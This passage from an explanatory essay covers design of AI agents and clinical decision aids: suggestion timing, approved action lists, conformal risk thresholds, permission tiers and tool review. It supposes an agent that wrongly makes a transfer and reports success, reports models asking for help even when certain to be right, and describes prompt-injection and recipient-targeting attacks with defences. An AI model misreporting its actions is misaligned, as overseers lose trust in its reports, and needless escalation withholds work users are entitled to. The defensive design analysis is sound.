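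None of these trials shows that waiting makes doctors more accurate. The case for it depends on what happens when the machine is wrong. In an earlier radiology experiment, people who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people relied more on an AI when they saw its explanation before making their own assessment. Waiting therefore seems to weaken the influence of good advice as well as bad. In the 2014 trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues, the early list always included the right diagnosis, so the trial measured the benefit of early suggestions but not the harm of a list that leaves the right diagnosis out.

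Suggestions can still be useful after people have made their own plans. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, clinicians and students recorded their plans for a case and then consulted Isabel, the reminder system. They added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 94 of 751 case episodes (12.5%) and dropped none. But in 44 episodes they removed an important test from their plan.

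The AI's suggestions can also be influenced by seeing the doctor's answer first. In a sample of cases that Everett and colleagues examined, the AI's suggestions included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first, but 48% of the time when it had already seen the doctor's answer, even though it was instructed to work independently. A list that mostly repeats the doctor's ideas offers little protection against a missed diagnosis. Software can avoid this by generating the list before the doctor types anything and showing it later.

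Format may matter as much as timing. The early list in the 2014 trial was in random order, whereas the radiologists who followed GPT-4's mistakes saw a ranked list. A designer could show a broad, unranked list at the start and hold back the ranking until the doctor has answered. This would give the doctor more options to consider without recommending one, though these trials did not test it. Similarly, the refund agent could show a colleague the customer's request before its own proposal, so that the colleague doesn't start by judging whether a transfer looks reasonable.

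*From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) suggests another way to make people think first. Some of the study's 12 clinicians wrote a referral note to a specialist and then gave it to the AI as their question. They engaged with the AI more deeply than clinicians who typed short questions. The study was small and did not show that their decisions improved.

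### Free proposals with restricted execution

A designer can leave generation open and restrict only what the software will run. If a customer asks for a refund, the agent can write "return £40 to the card used for this order". Refunds are not on the software's list of approved actions, so it passes the proposal to an employee who can issue them. An action mask would have prevented the agent from proposing the refund.

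An approved list of actions doesn't stop the agent from proposing a harmful transfer if transfers are on the list. The software would also have to check what the transfer is for, perhaps by allowing payments only to suppliers with an unpaid invoice. And if most proposals go to a human reviewer, the reviewer may soon start approving them without checking them.

Lists of approved actions are hard to write for an agent that works through a screen, where one tap can do almost anything. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative for phones. The agent proposes a tap, a swipe or some text, and a second model estimates the risk of that action on that screen. Low-risk actions run immediately. For the others, a third model recommends asking the user, having the agent think again, or stopping. All three models work from the user's original goal and treat text on the screen as evidence,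 not as instructions, to make prompt injection harder.

The risk threshold comes from a method related to conformal prediction. The designer collects *n* past actions, labels each as harmful or harmless, and chooses the highest threshold for which

(*H* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *H* is the number of harmful actions that would have run and α is the risk the user accepts. With 999 past actions and a limit of 1%, *H* can be at most 9.

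The formula limits harmful automatic actions as a share of all proposals, although Feng and colleagues describe it as a limit on the share of automatic actions that are harmful. If only half of the proposals run automatically, a 1% limit allows up to 2% of those that run to be harmful. For a cautious system that blocks many proposals, the measure may therefore understate how often the actions it lets through are harmful. The limit also holds only while new actions resemble past ones, and phone apps change often. The researchers propose giving more weight to examples that resemble current use, which helps only if such examples exist.

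The agent could also write its own restrictions. In *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists three to five safety rules for the task, such as "do not delete protected files". It then generates many candidate answers or plans, combines the better ones and alters the worse ones. If every candidate breaks the rules, the system halts. On tasks with simulated tools, this cut GPT-4's rate of unsafe behaviour from 22.2% to 7.0%, while its helpfulness score fell slightly, from 7.57 to 7.28.

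The rules can cover dangers that the user forgot to mention. But nobody reviews them before use, and the model can overlook the same danger both when it writes the rules and when it makes the plan. Another language model chose among the candidates, and GPT-4 judged the final behaviour, so a danger that all these models overlook could have gone unnoticed. A more cautious designer could treat the model's rules as suggestions and have a person turn the good ones into fixed rules for later tasks. For the refund agent, "never use a transfer to return a customer's payment" would be worth keeping.

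### More permission for actions that are harder to undo

Requiring a person to approve every action wastes their attention on trivial ones. Permission tiers let an agent do more on its own when its mistakes are easy to reverse. In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) distinguish four things an agent can do: stay silent, ask, assist with a suggestion or draft that the user can reject, or act. They also separate what the agent believes the user wants from what the user has permitted. A ledger records which actions the user has authorised, on what, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified decision by the user can change the ledger, so the agent can't treat a customer's satisfaction with the last three refunds as permission to issue a fourth.

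How sure an agent should be before it acts depends on the cost of a mistake. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent that knows its own chance of being right should act only if that chance is at least

1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error).

The next table applies this to a refund agent with a few more tools. The costs of errors are invented, as is the £3 that a colleague's answer costs the company.

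| Action | Cost of an error | Act without asking if the chance of being right is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Under £3 | Any level |
| Draft a refund request | £4 | 25% |
| Put the order on hold | £12 | 75% |
| Transfer £300 | £300 | 99% |

Models don't follow this rule by themselves. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight of them on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini asked for help half the time when that accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so when it was about 91%. Two models would have asked at least half the time even if they were certain to be right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones. When given no accuracy figure, the models behaved in 66% of the conditions tested as if they were more accurate than they were.

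Telling a model how bad errors are helped mainly when the model could also reason at length. When an error counted as four times as bad as a question, this information and longer reasoning together raised GPT-5-mini's share of right decisions about when to ask from 64.7% to 87.1%. Further training made a small Qwen model almost perfect, but only when it received an accuracy figure for each case. Without one, it made up a figure and was right about 84% of the time. A rule such as "always ask before a transfer", which needs no estimate of confidence, is therefore safer in ordinary software than in the model.

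Tiers fail when the designer misjudges what can be undone, as in the PocketOS case, where a deletion took effect immediately if a program requested it. The salary leak began with reading, an action that looks harmless. Small reversible actions can also become hard to undo in large numbers, since a company can easily release one order from hold but not 10,000 the day before a holiday.

A single tool can also belong to several tiers. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out that an outside email can be allowed to influence the text of a message but should never determine who receives a payment. They set a separate risk limit for each kind of argument, because an average can hide failures in the dangerous ones. In one test, a system with a 10% limit on average risk broke the rules in only 2.9% of arguments, yet it let through every attack on a recipient or similar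 target.

This extra protection made the method much less useful. With a 1% limit on such targets, the researchers' method kept violations between 0% and 0.3%, but its usefulness score was only 9.4% to 14.9%, while some looser methods scored as high as 43.0%. The test also gave the software clues about the attacks that it would not have in practice. For the refund agent, it would be simpler to have ordinary software fill in the recipient from the order, so that the model has no control over it.

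### Adding to the list

Abstentions and rejected proposals show a company what its list lacks. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 requests a month and its tools cover 900 of them. The other 100 include 60 requests for refunds, ten for each of three other tasks, and ten that are all different. A refund tool would raise coverage from 90% to 96%, and three more tools would raise it to 99%. Covering the last ten requests would take ten more tools, and the agent might use each one once a month or never again.

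The share of requests that were the only ones of their kind can also be used to estimate the chance that the next request will be of a kind nobody has seen. By this standard statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate, the chance here is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The company will therefore still need an exit option, however many tools it adds.

A new tool should be narrower than the proposals that led to it. The refund tool could accept only an order number, and ordinary software could look up the amount and the original card. The agent could still refund the wrong order, but it couldn't send the money to a card that hadn't paid for that order.

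The log only records abstentions, so it will miss the worst cases, where an agent wrongly makes a transfer and reports success. The company would also have to check complaints and a random sample of completed requests. It shouldn't add a tool merely because it receives many requests for it, since an attacker can send the same request 60 times.

The 2017 trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues offers a model for reviewing additions. Two academic family doctors separately listed diagnoses for each patient, then agreed on a joint list. The researchers merged this with suggestions from two diagnostic programs, DXplain and Isabel, and a third doctor checked the result for implausible and duplicate entries. The software could suggest diagnoses the doctors had not thought of, but it couldn't add anything to the final list by itself. Reviewing an agent's tools also requires an engineer, because someone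 in the payments team can judge whether a refund is appropriate but an engineer has to establish what the code and its access token can do.

Entries still need review after they are added to the list. Isabel Healthcare's *Isabel DDx Companion* describes 22 years of testing and tuning with feedback from clinicians. This is the seller's own account and doesn't show how much the changes improved diagnosis, but it suggests how long the work can last.

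New tools also have no past examples to learn from. In Rahman and colleagues' method, the lowest risk limit that *n* past examples can support is 1/(*n* + 1). A limit of 1% therefore needs at least 99 examples, and with only 99, the software can't let through any known violation. In their data, arguments containing passwords or similar credentials were so rare that the lowest possible limit averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model, so they had to group these arguments with other high-risk ones.

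The payment company could have a colleague approve the first 99 refunds, which would take 33 working days at three a day. It would also have to recalibrate any conformal threshold, because a new option changes the probabilities of the old ones. Recalibration can be fairly quick. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label their examples for single-step tasks, and about four hours for longer ones.

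A list of tools becomes harder to check as it grows because each new tool can combine with all the others. Adding a thirteenth tool to a list of 12 creates 25 new ordered pairs to check, including the new tool used twice in a row. Adding one to a list of 100 creates 201. At five minutes per pair, the review takes about two hours in the first case and 17 in the second.

Reviewers can no longer check the list in practice when tools are added faster than they can examine each one against the existing tools. With 100 tools and two additions a week, this checking would be nearly a full-time job for one person. Reviewers under this pressure are likely to read only the new entry and approve it if it looks harmless on its own. The company can delay this problem by removing tools the agent rarely uses, or by splitting the agent into several with short lists, provided that those agents can't pass data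 to each other unchecked.
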